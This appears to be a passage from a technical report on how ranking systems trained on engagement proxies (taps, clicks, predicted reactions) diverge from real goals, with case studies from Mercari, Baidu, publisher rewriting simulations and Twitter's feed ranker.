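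The formula also gives a rule for choosing n, the number of draws. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM), and for best-of-n the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1. So n can grow in proportion to the amount of relevant feedback, and a team that doubles its comparisons can roughly double n. The theory leaves a wide range for the starting value of n, so engineers still have to find it by checking quality directly.

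## Ranking a marketplace feed by taps at Mercari

In the gold-model experiments, a large reward model supplied the "true" quality of every answer. An online shop has no such score, but it can count purchases to check whether a reranker that increases taps also increases sales. Engineers at Mercari, Japan's largest marketplace for sales between individuals, ran this check on three rerankers in their app. *Problem Formulation over Feature Engineering*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Watanabe, Shido and colleagues, reports that the first two raised taps but lowered purchases. The third, which was trained on a scale running from views to purchases, raised both.

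### Two rerankers trained on taps

Mercari has 23 million monthly users and over 4 billion listed items. One component of its home screen recommends items from the whole marketplace. For each user, a retriever fetches 500 candidates by comparing 64 numbers that describe the user with 64 that describe each item. A small neural network then reorders the candidates, and the app displays up to 50. In every test, the control group saw the retriever's order, so the results measure what the reranker adds to retrieval alone.

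The engineers tracked the tap rate, the share of sessions showing the component in which the user tapped at least one of its items. They also tracked transactions per user, counting only purchases credited to the component. Their first-touch rule credits a purchase to whichever part of the home feed first led the buyer to the item's page.

The Round 1 reranker predicted the probability of a tap from the retriever's numbers and the item's freshness. It learned from one week of sessions that contained a tap, using the top four items in each. The engineers assumed that more taps at the start of a user's path would mean more purchases at the end. In a two-week test with about 2.1 million users per arm, the tap rate rose by 5.1% and transactions per user fell by 12.6%.

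The team suspected that the model had too little information to separate items people like to look at from items they buy. For Round 2, they gave it numerical summaries of each item's photos and text. Before the live test, the best combination of inputs raised recall at 1, the share of tapped items that the model ranked first, from 0.2335 to 0.2517. In the live test, with about 2.9 million users per arm, the tap rate rose by 9.2%, but transactions fell by 18.6%. The team deployed neither model.

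### Why better tap prediction cost more purchases

The Round 2 model had more information than the Round 1 model and predicted taps better. It drew more taps, but purchases fell further, which suggests that Round 1 did not fail for lack of information.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of the people who see a worn ¥15,000 designer bag, 10% tap it and 1 in 1,000 buys it. For a ¥2,000 phone case, 6% tap and 3 in 1,000 buy. A reranker that can't tell the two apart puts each first half the time, so the top position averages 2 sales per 1,000 views. Once the reranker can use the photos, it learns that the bag attracts more taps and always puts it first, and sales fall to 1 per 1,000. A larger network would only predict the bag's advantage in taps more precisely. More click data likewise made the wrong order more certain for the laptop query.

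Watanabe and colleagues suggest that taps and purchases may be negatively related in marketplaces like theirs. The two tests don't establish this, because the retriever used in both had learned from users' purchase histories. The control order therefore already reflected what people buy, and a tap ranking could do worse than that order even if taps were a weak positive sign of a purchase. Round 1's reranker also worked almost entirely from the retriever's numbers, so it may have stayed closer to the retriever's order than Round 2's did. Under either explanation, the problem is using taps as the label, because predicting them more accurately moves the ranking further from what people buy.

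Purchases fell with both models, but the difference between the 12.6% and 18.6% losses is less certain because the two rounds were separate experiments.

### What the tap models promoted

Both models favoured expensive and damaged goods. Items priced at ¥10,000 or more appeared 35% more often than in the control in Round 1 and 18% more often in Round 2. For items in "bad" condition, the increases were 48% and 37%. Both models also favoured items that were historically about 10% less likely to sell within a week of listing. Users may tap on expensive or damaged items out of curiosity and then not buy them.

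Price and condition can't fully explain the loss of purchases, though, because both skews were smaller in Round 2, when the loss was larger. The photos and text probably helped the model find other things that attract taps without leading to sales, but the published breakdown doesn't identify them.

The loss appeared late, when users started a purchase, so a team tracking only taps, reading time and likes would have missed it. Time on item pages and the rate of likes stayed level or rose slightly. But among users who had liked an item from the component, 2.99% started a purchase under the Round 1 model, compared with 3.69% in the control group, a relative fall of 19%.

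This is the opposite of the result at Taobao, where a click-trained model raised purchases. The training data may account for the difference. The Taobao model in *Equip Pre-ranking with Target Attention by Residual Quantization* also learned from items users never saw, while Mercari's tap models learned only from items users had seen, in sessions with at least one tap.

### A label that runs from view to purchase

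The engineers had avoided purchases as a label because purchases are rare. In the data they later used for Round 3, 30.8% of the rows had a tap and only 1.28% had a purchase within seven days, a ratio of about 24 to 1. A model that predicts purchases one item at a time therefore sees almost nothing but negative examples. For Round 3, they graded each item by the furthest point the user reached:

- **4:** bought the item within seven days
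- **3:** liked it, or interacted with the recommendations on its page
- **2:** expanded the description
- **1:** tapped it and stayed for at least three seconds
- **0:** none of these

Under this scale, an item gets a 0 when a user taps it and leaves at once. The earlier tap label counted that visit as a full success, the same as a visit that ended in a purchase.

The team trained the model on these grades with LambdaRank. For each pair of items in a session with different grades, LambdaRank pushes the higher-graded item's score up and the other's down by the same amount. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, compares these pushes to little arrows attached to the results. A push is strong when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and LambdaRank weights it by how much swapping the two items would change NDCG.

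The weighting matters because just counting wrongly ordered pairs can reward a worse list. Burges, Ragno and Le give an example in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, where the only two relevant results are at the top and bottom of the list. In a list of ten, eight irrelevant results rank above the lower one, which makes eight wrong pairs. Moving the relevant results to positions 2 and 3 leaves two wrong pairs, but the user now sees an irrelevant result first.

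For each pair in which item i has a higher grade than item j, with scores sᵢ and sⱼ, Mercari's loss adds the term

|ΔNDCG| × ln(1 + e^(−σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where σ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference in scores. The logarithm is close to zero when item i already scores far above item j, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the order is wrong.

In Burges's version of NDCG, a grade g counts as 2^g − 1, so grades 0 to 4 are worth 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15. Suppose a session has four items, and the model ranks an item with grade 1 first, two with grade 0 next and the purchased item, with grade 4, last. Swapping the first and last items would change NDCG by 0.51, while swapping the first and second would change it by only 0.02. The NDCG factor is about 22 times as large for the pair containing the purchase. With the old tap label, the first and last items would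 both have counted as 1, so the loss would not have favored ranking the purchased item above the other.

Round 3 kept the same network design and the photo summaries and added no new kinds of input. The live results, all relative to the retriever's order, were:

| Reranker | Tap rate | Transactions per user | Buyer conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, taps | +5.1% | −12.6% | −11.5% |
| Round 2, taps with photos and text | +9.2% | −18.6% | −15.5% |
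| Round 3, graded label with LambdaRank | +17.6% | +19.2% | +21.0% |

The buyer conversion rate uses the same first-touch rule as transactions. With samples this large, all of the changes are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). Mercari deployed the Round 3 model.

### Three objectives on the same data

Round 3 differed from the earlier tests in several ways, so Watanabe and colleagues also trained three models offline on the same 44.3 million rows, with the same inputs and network. One predicted taps, one predicted purchases, and one used the graded label with LambdaRank. They then scored each model's rankings by NDCG over the top ten positions, calculated separately for each kind of label:

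| Training objective | NDCG for taps | NDCG for purchases | NDCG for grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps | 0.749 | 0.719 | 0.731 |
| Purchases | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.685 |
| Grades with LambdaRank | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

The margin of error is about 0.002 throughout. The purchase column covers only the 5% of sessions that included a purchase, which is still 55,041 sessions.

The graded model ranked purchases better than the tap model and was slightly better at ranking taps. The purchase model ranked purchases best, beating the graded model by 0.032, but was worst on the other two measures. Mercari chose the graded model because the component is supposed to encourage sales as well as browsing, including by people who aren't ready to buy, which is a reasonable product decision. The team's other argument, that purchases are too rare to train on alone, is weaker, since the purchase model still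 ranked them best. Nobody tested the purchase model on live users, so it might have led to more sales than the model Mercari deployed.

The offline comparison also has no row for the retriever's order. It shows that the tap objective is worse for purchases than the alternatives, but only the live tests provide evidence that it is worse than having no reranker.

### Other explanations for the reversal

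The reversal from an 18.6% loss to a 19.2% gain probably overstates the effect of the new objective. Before Round 3, Mercari replaced the retriever with a version that learned from views and likes as well as purchases. Both arms of the Round 3 test used it, so the comparison within that test is fair. But the control order had changed, possibly becoming less focused on purchases, which would make it easier to beat. Round 3 also used three weeks of data instead of one and considered every item users had seen in a session, not just the top four.

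The tap results suggest that these other changes mattered. The graded model beat the tap model on taps by only 0.006 offline, yet its live gain in tap rate was almost twice that of Round 2. Offline scores don't translate directly into live gains, but such a small advantage seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The label and the loss also changed together, even in the offline comparison, so Mercari's data can't separate their effects. A test at the Swiss online retailer Digitec Galaxus comes closer to isolating the label's effect. In *Clicks Versus Conversion*, Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) trained three rankers for a panel of similar products, one with clicks as the label, one with additions to the shopping cart and one with orders. Each ranker used the same type of model, the same inputs and 3 million training examples. For twelve days, the researchers compared the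 three rankers with the retriever's own ranking.

The click-trained ranker brought no significant improvement, even in clicks, probably because the retriever's ranking already reflected what people click on. It did no significant harm either, so this result differs from Mercari's. The order-trained ranker lost a small but significant share of clicks but raised the value of goods sold by more than five times as much as the click-trained one. Changing only the training label can therefore change sales substantially. Because purchases were scarce, Weiss and colleagues trained the order model only on panels that had led to at least one order, which made about 16% of its examples positive.

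Mercari's purchase figures are also limited because they cover one component rather than the whole marketplace. Someone who doesn't find a phone case in the recommendations may search for one and buy it anyway, so the component can lose a sale that Mercari still makes. Similarly, some of Round 3's gain may be sales that other parts of the home feed would have made. First-touch credit also tends to rise with taps, since every tap is another chance for the component to be the first to lead a buyer to an item. This makes the losses in Rounds 1 and 2 more convincing, because they occurred despite more taps, and the gain in Round 3 less convincing.

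Airbnb measured such a shift between listings. *OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaced the host's cover photo in search results with the one a click-trained model expected to attract the most clicks. The click rate rose by 0.32%, but the number of people who booked did not rise significantly (+0.075%, 95% confidence interval −0.14% to +0.29%). The extra interest mostly moved bookings from one listing to another. A team that counted only bookings at the listings that gained clicks could have mistaken this for growth. To rule out the same error, Mercari would need total purchases per user in each arm, which the Mercari paper doesn't report.

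None of Mercari's tests lasted more than 14 days, so they don't show whether buyers came back, and the results could look better or worse over a longer period. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) cites a reversal at YouTube, which lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

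The paper is also a company's account of its own system, which outsiders can't rerun. It did pass peer review at a workshop. At least three reviewers read each submission, and the workshop accepted 20 of 29, according to Chichani (2026) in *Preface to the SIGIR 2026 Workshop on eCommerce*.

### The new label is still engagement feedback

Mercari fixed its reranker with a new label whose grades all come from logged user behaviour rather than from experts or surveys. Three of the four positive grades record viewing, reading, liking or browsing. Purchases are closer to the company's goal than taps, but they are also a proxy, since a purchase is graded 4 even if the buyer receives a bag in worse condition than the photos suggested.

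The grade given to likes is a more immediate concern. In Round 1, likes did not fall but a smaller share of them led to purchases, yet the new label gives a like the second-highest grade. With Burges's values, a like is worth 7 and a purchase 15, so a model can still gain by promoting items that people like but don't buy. The live results suggest that this did not outweigh the benefit of including purchases, but the graded model's lower purchase score offline shows that the compromise has a drawback. Watanabe and colleagues plan to try other values for the grades.

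Other retailers add up actions instead of taking the furthest one. The label in *Enhancing Relevance of Embedding-based Retrieval at Walmart* (2024) weights an order at 1, an addition to the cart at 0.1, a click at 0.01 and an appearance on the screen at 0.001. A product with no orders therefore gets as much credit from 300 clicks as it would from three orders. Small weights limit the influence of clicks only if there aren't too many clicks.

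The American retailer Target sets its weights from the data. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (Gaydhani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a purchase a weight of 1 and a click a weight equal to total purchases divided by total clicks. If there are 50 clicks for every purchase, a click is worth 0.02. The method weights additions to the cart the same way, then rescales the totals so that the best product for each query gets a 4. In a two-week test using the same model, inputs and loss, the purchase rate rose by 2.85% over the old ranking system with this label and by 2.38% with the company's existing graded label.

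The improvement came from the most common queries, where the gain grew from 4.39% to 5.27%. It shrank from 2.87% to 2.56% on moderately common queries and hardly changed on rare ones. Clicks on both of these less common groups fell by more than 2% relative to the old system even though purchases rose, so a team that launched rankers based on clicks alone would have rejected the new label for these queries. Gaydhani and colleagues tested each version only against the old system, so the new label's advantage over the existing one is uncertain.

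## Ranking web search by clicks at Baidu

Most web searches don't end in a purchase, so a search engine can't check clicks against sales as Mercari did, but it can pay experts to grade results. Baidu, which runs one of the largest Chinese search engines, has published both click logs and expert grades. In the main study of this data, every reranker trained on clicks scored worse on the expert grades than BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s. Correcting the clicks for each result's position on the page made little difference.

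### Position bias and its correction

People look at the top of a results page first and often go no further, so a result's rank affects its clicks regardless of its quality. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) simulates clicks at rates it describes as very close to those in Baidu's real logs: 42% for the first result, 16% for the second and 4% for the tenth. The first result deserves part of its lead because the engine tries to put the best page there, but the rest is position bias.

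Researchers usually separate the two with an examination model, which assumes that people click a result only if they look at it and find it relevant:

P(click) = P(examined at that rank) × P(found relevant)

Suppose result A is at rank 1, where users examine it in 90% of searches and click it in 18%. Result B is at rank 5, where users examine it in 30% of searches and click it in 12%. A gets more clicks, but dividing each click rate by its examination rate gives an estimated relevance of 0.18/0.90 = 0.20 for A and 0.12/0.30 = 0.40 for B, so B should rank above A.

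Search logs don't record what people looked at, so the examination rates are also estimates. One method uses pages that the engine has shown at several ranks for the same query. If a page gets clicks in 18% of searches at rank 1 and 6% at rank 5, users presumably examine rank 5 a third as often, since the page is the same.

Unbiased learning to rank makes this correction while the model trains. Its most direct form, inverse propensity scoring, gives more weight to clicks at ranks that people rarely examine. In the example, a click at rank 5 counts three times as much as one at rank 1. Over 1,000 searches, A's 180 clicks still count as 180 and B's 120 count as 360, which restores the ratio of 1 to 2. But at a rank people examine only 2% of the time, one accidental click would count as 45, so engineers often cap the weights.

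Other methods learn relevance and examination together. A two-tower model has one part that scores the page for the query and another that scores the rank. It combines the two scores to predict clicks, and engineers rank pages by the first score alone.

Expectation-maximisation, another of these methods, handles unclicked results by estimating how likely it is that the user never saw them. *CLAX* (2025), which describes a software library for click models, gives the formula:

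P(relevant, given no click) = (1 − examination) × relevance / (1 − examination × relevance)

If a user doesn't click A, the probability that A is relevant to that user falls from 0.20 to 0.02, because the user almost certainly saw A. For B, the probability falls only from 0.40 to 0.32. Training on raw clicks treats both results as equally rejected.

### Early evidence that clicks improve search

There is good evidence that data on user behaviour can improve web search. *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior* (Agichtein, Brill and Dumais, 2006) tested this with 3,000 queries and 12 million user interactions from a popular search engine. Human judges graded about 30 results per query, and the researchers measured how often each ranker put a relevant page first.

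A baseline using word matching and links did so for 50% of queries. Moving every clicked result above every unclicked one raised this to 58%. Training a ranker on the baseline's score and a full set of behaviour measures, including time spent on the page, raised it to 62%. A ranker with hundreds of other inputs but no behaviour data reached 60%, and adding the behaviour measures raised that to 63%.

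The paper's headline gain of 31% comes from adding behaviour data to the simpler baseline, and it covers only the queries that had usable data. On those queries, which were fewer than half of the total, the share with a relevant page first rose from 52.5% to 68.7%. The same data improved the richer ranker by 10%. Most of the benefit went to queries the baseline handled badly, and behaviour data made results worse for queries it already handled well.

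Agichtein and colleagues used behaviour as an input and trained their rankers on the human grades, so the grades determined the weight each ranker gave to clicks. This mattered because clicks were often misleading. When the first relevant result was at rank 5, users clicked more on the irrelevant results above it. One input compared a result's clicks with the number expected at its rank, which is a form of position correction.

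### Clicks as training labels at Baidu

In the Baidu-ULTR dataset, clicks are instead the labels from which a ranker learns. The dataset contains more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. Experts separately graded the results for about 7,000 queries on a scale from 0 to 4, for testing only.

Lixin Zou and colleagues, who released the data, compared four position corrections and found that none did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, doubted that this was a fair test. They found that randomly ordering the test pages scored higher than every model in the original comparison. One of the corrections also used examination rates from a software package instead of ones estimated from Baidu's logs, and about a fifth of the documents were placeholders with no useful content.

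The researchers removed the placeholders and estimated the examination rates in four ways, all of which showed a strong bias towards the top ranks. They then trained small rerankers on about 1.8 million sessions. Some rerankers received a numerical summary of the query and page from a language model they had trained on Baidu's clicks, and others received word-matching scores, including BM25. BM25 scores a page by how often the query's words appear in it, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for page length.

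The table shows DCG over the first ten results, which is NDCG before dividing by the best possible score. Random order scores 6.69 and BM25 scores 9.54.

| Training method | Language-model summaries | Word-matching scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, raw clicks | 7.55 | 6.76 |
| Pointwise, inverse propensity scoring | 7.44 | 6.72 |
| Pointwise, two-tower | 7.64 | 6.70 |
| Listwise, raw clicks | 7.84 | 7.44 |
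| Listwise, inverse propensity scoring | 7.89 | 7.52 |
| LambdaRank, raw clicks | 8.23 | 7.81 |
| LambdaRank, pairwise correction | 8.22 | 7.76 |

Position correction changed the score by about 0.1 at most within each training method, sometimes for the worse. Switching from pointwise training to LambdaRank on the same raw clicks raised it by 0.7 with one set of inputs and 1.1 with the other.

Hager and colleagues also trained six full language models from scratch, which took about two days each on four high-end processors. Listwise training on raw clicks gave the best result in the study, 8.48. Adding inverse propensity scoring cut this to 7.45. The two-tower correction raised the pointwise model from 7.25 to 7.46, still far below uncorrected listwise training. Even the best model's gain over random order was only about 63% of BM25's gain.

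The rerankers with word-matching inputs received the BM25 score directly, so any of them could have scored 9.54 by outputting it unchanged. After training on clicks, the best of them scored 7.81.

BM25 was also hard to beat in an earlier competition on the same data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *THUIR at WSDM Cup 2023 Task 1*, report that BM25 with its default settings scored 9.42, good enough for the top three. Their own click-trained language model kept improving at predicting clicks, but its ranking score stayed at about 7.0. They suspect a bug in the organisers' code, so this result deserves little weight.

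Hager and colleagues also found that better click prediction didn't mean better ranking in their own models. With word-matching inputs, the two-tower correction reduced the error in predicting clicks from 0.247 to 0.228, but the ranking score fell from 6.76 to 6.70. A model can predict clicks better just by learning that people click the first result, which doesn't help it rank the pages.

### Why the click-trained models fell short

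*CLAX* separates a result's attractiveness, the chance that someone who sees it will click, from the user's satisfaction after opening the page. Position correction estimates only attractiveness. Result B's figure of 0.40 means that 40% of the people who see B click on it, so if B's title makes the page sound better than it is, the correction moves a disappointing page to the top. A page whose summary already answers the question may get no click. Baidu's logs include time spent on a page and returns to the results, which could help identify disappointed users, but Hager and colleagues left these signals out.

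The logs also come from an engine that had already chosen which pages to show. The models trained on the top ten results, whereas the experts graded pages sampled from the top 1,000 candidates. Nearly every page in the top ten probably matches the query's words well, so word matching does little to predict which of them people will click. A close match could even predict fewer clicks, because a page that reached the top ten with few matching words must have some other strength, such as a trusted source. A model trained on these pages could learn to ignore BM25 or count a high score against a page, then fail on the wider set of candidates, where word matching separates relevant pages from irrelevant ones.

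This seems the most plausible explanation for the models' failure to use BM25, although Hager and colleagues didn't test it. An experiment on logs from Sogou, another Chinese search engine, offers some support. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) added pages that people had judged irrelevant to the training data. Models trained on clicks then became better at separating relevant pages from irrelevant ones and at ordering the relevant ones. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers had only ten pages judged irrelevant.

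A well-tuned engine can also make the correction for position bias unreliable. If the engine always shows page A at rank 1 and page B at rank 5, nobody can tell from the logs whether A gets more clicks because of its rank or its relevance. Examination rates of 0.9 and 0.3 with relevance of 0.20 and 0.40 produce click rates of 18% and 12%. Examination rates of 0.6 at both ranks with relevance of 0.30 and 0.20 produce the same click rates, but B is the better page in the first case and A in the second. Only showing the same pages at different ranks can distinguish the two cases. Hager and colleagues think this problem is unlikely to explain their results, because their four estimates of position bias agreed. But those estimates relied on pages that Baidu had moved for its own reasons, not at random, so they could share an error.

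*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) describes studies in which two-tower models got steadily worse as the engine that produced the clicks got better. Its own analysis finds that the engine's ranking can distort these models in ways other than limiting variation in rank, and that reweighting the data helps when the model describes users wrongly. Improving the live ranker can therefore make its logs less useful for training the next one.

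The examination model assumes that the chance of looking at a result depends only on its rank. This may well be wrong, since people also react to neighbouring results and trust whatever the engine puts first. Hager and colleagues object that these effects would have to outweigh the strong position bias they measured, while in earlier simulations, corrections based on the simple model helped even when simulated users behaved in more complex ways.

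On the Sogou data, a better model of users seems to help a little. Yu and colleagues found that correcting for position alone gave an NDCG of about 0.87 over the top ten results, the same as using raw clicks. A method designed to keep the model from overestimating how often users examine the top results raised NDCG for the first result from 0.70 to 0.72 but left the top-ten score almost unchanged.

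The experts may also be wrong, because they have to guess from a short query what each user wanted. If users wanted something else, the click-trained rankings could be better than their scores suggest. Baidu's dataset is not enough to settle this, partly because only about 13% of the graded queries appear in the click logs that Hager and colleagues used for training.

Much of the shortfall, though, comes from how the models learned from the clicks, so disagreement between experts and users is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The language models learned from the same clicks, but their scores ranged from 6.30, below the score for random order, to 8.48, depending on the training method.

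### Where clicks still help

Training on clicks worked better for popular queries when Yu and colleagues compared two rankers using separate, private data from Baidu. They trained one on clicks, with the best correction they had found, and the other on grades from a language model. The language model graded about 2.6 million query-page pairs in less than eight hours on eight processors. The table gives NDCG over the top ten results, based on human grades.

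| Training labels | All queries | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.606 | 0.627 | 0.638 | 0.571 |
| Language-model grades | 0.631 | 0.620 | 0.654 | 0.621 |

Clicks were slightly but significantly better for frequent queries, and clearly worse for rare ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a popular query has many pages on the right subject, and clicks help show which come from sources people trust. A language model has more trouble judging this from the text. Rare queries have few clicks to learn from, and the main task is to find a page on the right subject at all.

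The researchers then trained a ranker on both kinds of label, relying more on clicks for frequent queries and more on the language model's grades for the others. People who never saw the clicks judged the rankings to be better at every level of query frequency, so clicks carry information that the language model's grades miss.

*RewardRank* (2025) first trains a reward model to predict whether a user will click anything on a page of results, then trains a ranker to raise that prediction. In a test on Baidu searches with simulated clicks, the chance of at least one click was 53.6% with this ranker, compared with 52.4% with LambdaRank and 55.3% with the best possible order. Its NDCG, computed from logged clicks, was slightly lower than LambdaRank's, at 0.370 against 0.378. Which ranker is better can therefore depend on which click-based measure is used.

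The simulated users follow the simple examination model, so the test is weak evidence of whether real people would get better results. *RewardRank* also claims the best results so far with Baidu's real clicks. Its comparison uses figures from Hager and colleagues, whose best small reranker scored 8.23, so a method could beat all earlier click-trained methods and still score below BM25.

### Publishers who rewrite pages for the ranker

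BM25 scored well on a fixed set of pages whose publishers were not optimizing for BM25 in particular. If Baidu ranked by BM25 alone, publishers would soon repeat popular search terms throughout their pages, as webmasters did in the 1990s.

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this kind of response with a language model as the ranker. They used 20 queries in each of six subject areas, with 5 to 10 documents per query. In each of 20 rounds:

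1. The ranker orders the documents for each query five times, with the documents shuffled each time, and the simulation averages the results.
2. A program measures 25 features of each document, such as its length and number of headings, and finds the five that best distinguish the top tenth from the rest.
3. A second language model rewrites about 29% of the other documents so that those five features move towards the winners' average. Its instructions are to keep the facts and invent nothing.

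At the start and after every fifth round, a third language model scores each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5. The researchers calculate what they call alignment, the rank correlation between a document's quality score and its closeness to the winners' features. A value of 1 means the documents most like the winners are also the best, and 0 means there is no relationship.

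| Subject area | Alignment at start | After 20 rounds | Quality at start | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Alignment fell in all six areas. The documents moved towards the features of successful pages, but their average quality hardly changed, so those features became a weaker sign of quality. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in only 3.4% of them, so it was not the main cause of the fall.

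The researchers repeated the experiment with random targets in three of the areas to check whether any repeated rewriting would have the same effect. Alignment changed by +0.001 for retail, +0.014 for debate and −0.036 for news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. The debate comparison is weak because alignment in the random version started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall.

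The overall effect is consistent but small, and the correlations were low to begin with. They also changed unevenly. In news, alignment was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start, then dropped to 0.060 at round 20. An experiment that stopped at round 15 would have shown an improvement in news.

Such a ranker matters to publishers because its ordering affects which sources appear in generated answers. When the same model wrote answers with citations, a document it cited had outranked one it didn't cite about 85% of the time.

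The simulation used a fixed ranker that did not learn from users. Training a reranker on clicks gives publishers another way to influence it, because a more tempting title attracts clicks that become training data for the next version. Deepak P and colleagues doubt that keeping a ranking formula secret would stop so many clever publishers from gaming it, and they repeat the advice to choose a simple proxy that outsiders can barely influence. Clicks fit that advice poorly because publishers can influence them through the titles they write.

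## Ranking a social feed by predicted engagement at Twitter

Experts can grade whether a page answers a search query, but they can't say which posts a stranger wants in a social feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) therefore surveyed 806 Twitter users about the tweets that the company's ranker had picked for them. On average, users wanted these tweets slightly more than the newest ones from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, though, they preferred the newest ones, and the ranker's picks were much angrier.

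### How Twitter scored a tweet

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published much of its ranking code that spring. After a retrieval stage had gathered candidate tweets, a neural network called the Heavy Ranker predicted how likely the user was to take each of about ten actions on each tweet. The ranker multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and the website *Engagement Weight Calculator* give these weights, among others:

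| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet (now called a repost) | 1 |
| Click through to a profile | 12 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the tweet's author then engages with | 75 |

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. Counting only these three actions, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.13. The same user has a 2% chance of liking an insulting tweet about a politician, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 3% chance of replying, so it scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.41 = 0.43. The insulting tweet ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

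The formula also subtracted points for predicted complaints. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* puts the weight for reporting a tweet at roughly −369. Even a 0.1% chance that the user would report the insult would lower its score by 0.37 points and put the photo back on top. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want.

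### Two timelines for each user

Milli and colleagues collected their data in February 2023, before Twitter published these weights, so the ranker they audited may have used different weights. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. The researchers left out advertisements.

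Participants then rated all of these tweets, in random order, on how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also marked whether each tweet concerned a political or social issue. If it did, they rated its political leaning, whether the author expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

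The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The table shows how the ranked timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological tweets:

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

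The ranked timeline was also more partisan and contained more hostility to the reader's political opponents (both +0.24). Its tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had GPT-4 label the tweets' content instead of readers.

The differences in what readers wanted are small. If "no" counts as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the standard deviation can't exceed 1, so the overall gain is equivalent to at most 6 tweets in 100 moving up one step, such as from "indifferent" to "yes". The loss on political tweets is equivalent to at most 18 in 100 moving down one step.

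The overall result still favours the ranker, and since its political picks did worse, the gain probably came from non-political tweets. Readers also felt somewhat happier with the ranked timeline (+0.12), as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with ranking than without it. In a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, Twitter reported that users it surveyed were more satisfied when the best tweets came first. Twitter was describing its own product, but the audit's overall result agrees with its account.

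The audit compares full engagement ranking with none. In the gold-model experiments, a proxy could be overused and still give better results than no selection. Twitter's small overall gain therefore doesn't show that it used the right amount of engagement ranking, and a milder version might have pleased users more.

### Ranking by what users say they want

The researchers built a third timeline from what each user said they wanted (stated preferences) rather than from engagement, which reflects preferences inferred from behavior (revealed preferences). Out of about 20 tweets per user, they kept the ten that the user rated highest when asked about seeing more such tweets, breaking ties at random.

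Tweets in the new timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those in the ranked one, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

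The researchers reduced this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. The timeline then contained far fewer hostile tweets and did not show people more of their own side. Ties were common because there were only three possible answers, so the tie-break could change the order of many tweets.

These results are exploratory. The same person rated each tweet's emotional effect and said whether they wanted more like it, so removing unwanted tweets would almost automatically remove upsetting ones. About half of the 20 candidates also came from the engagement ranker, whereas a platform could choose from thousands of posts and might find polite ones from the other side that users would welcome.

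### When more engagement means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform that wants to please its users can fail if it observes only their behaviour. In their model, each user has impulsive preferences, which respond to whatever is on the screen, and considered preferences about whether the session is worth the time. Either can keep the user scrolling, but the user's benefit depends only on the considered preferences.

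A simplified version shows how engagement and benefit can move in opposite directions. Each post takes a minute to read, and a minute spent elsewhere is worth 1 point. The first 10 posts are worth 3 points each, so reading them gives a net benefit of 20. Later posts are worth nothing, so on reflection the user would stop after the tenth. After the tenth post and each later one, however, the user reads another on impulse with probability p, so the average number of wasted posts is p/(1 − p).

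| Worthwhile posts | Pull of impulse, p | Average minutes | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 34 | −4 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 16 | 29 |

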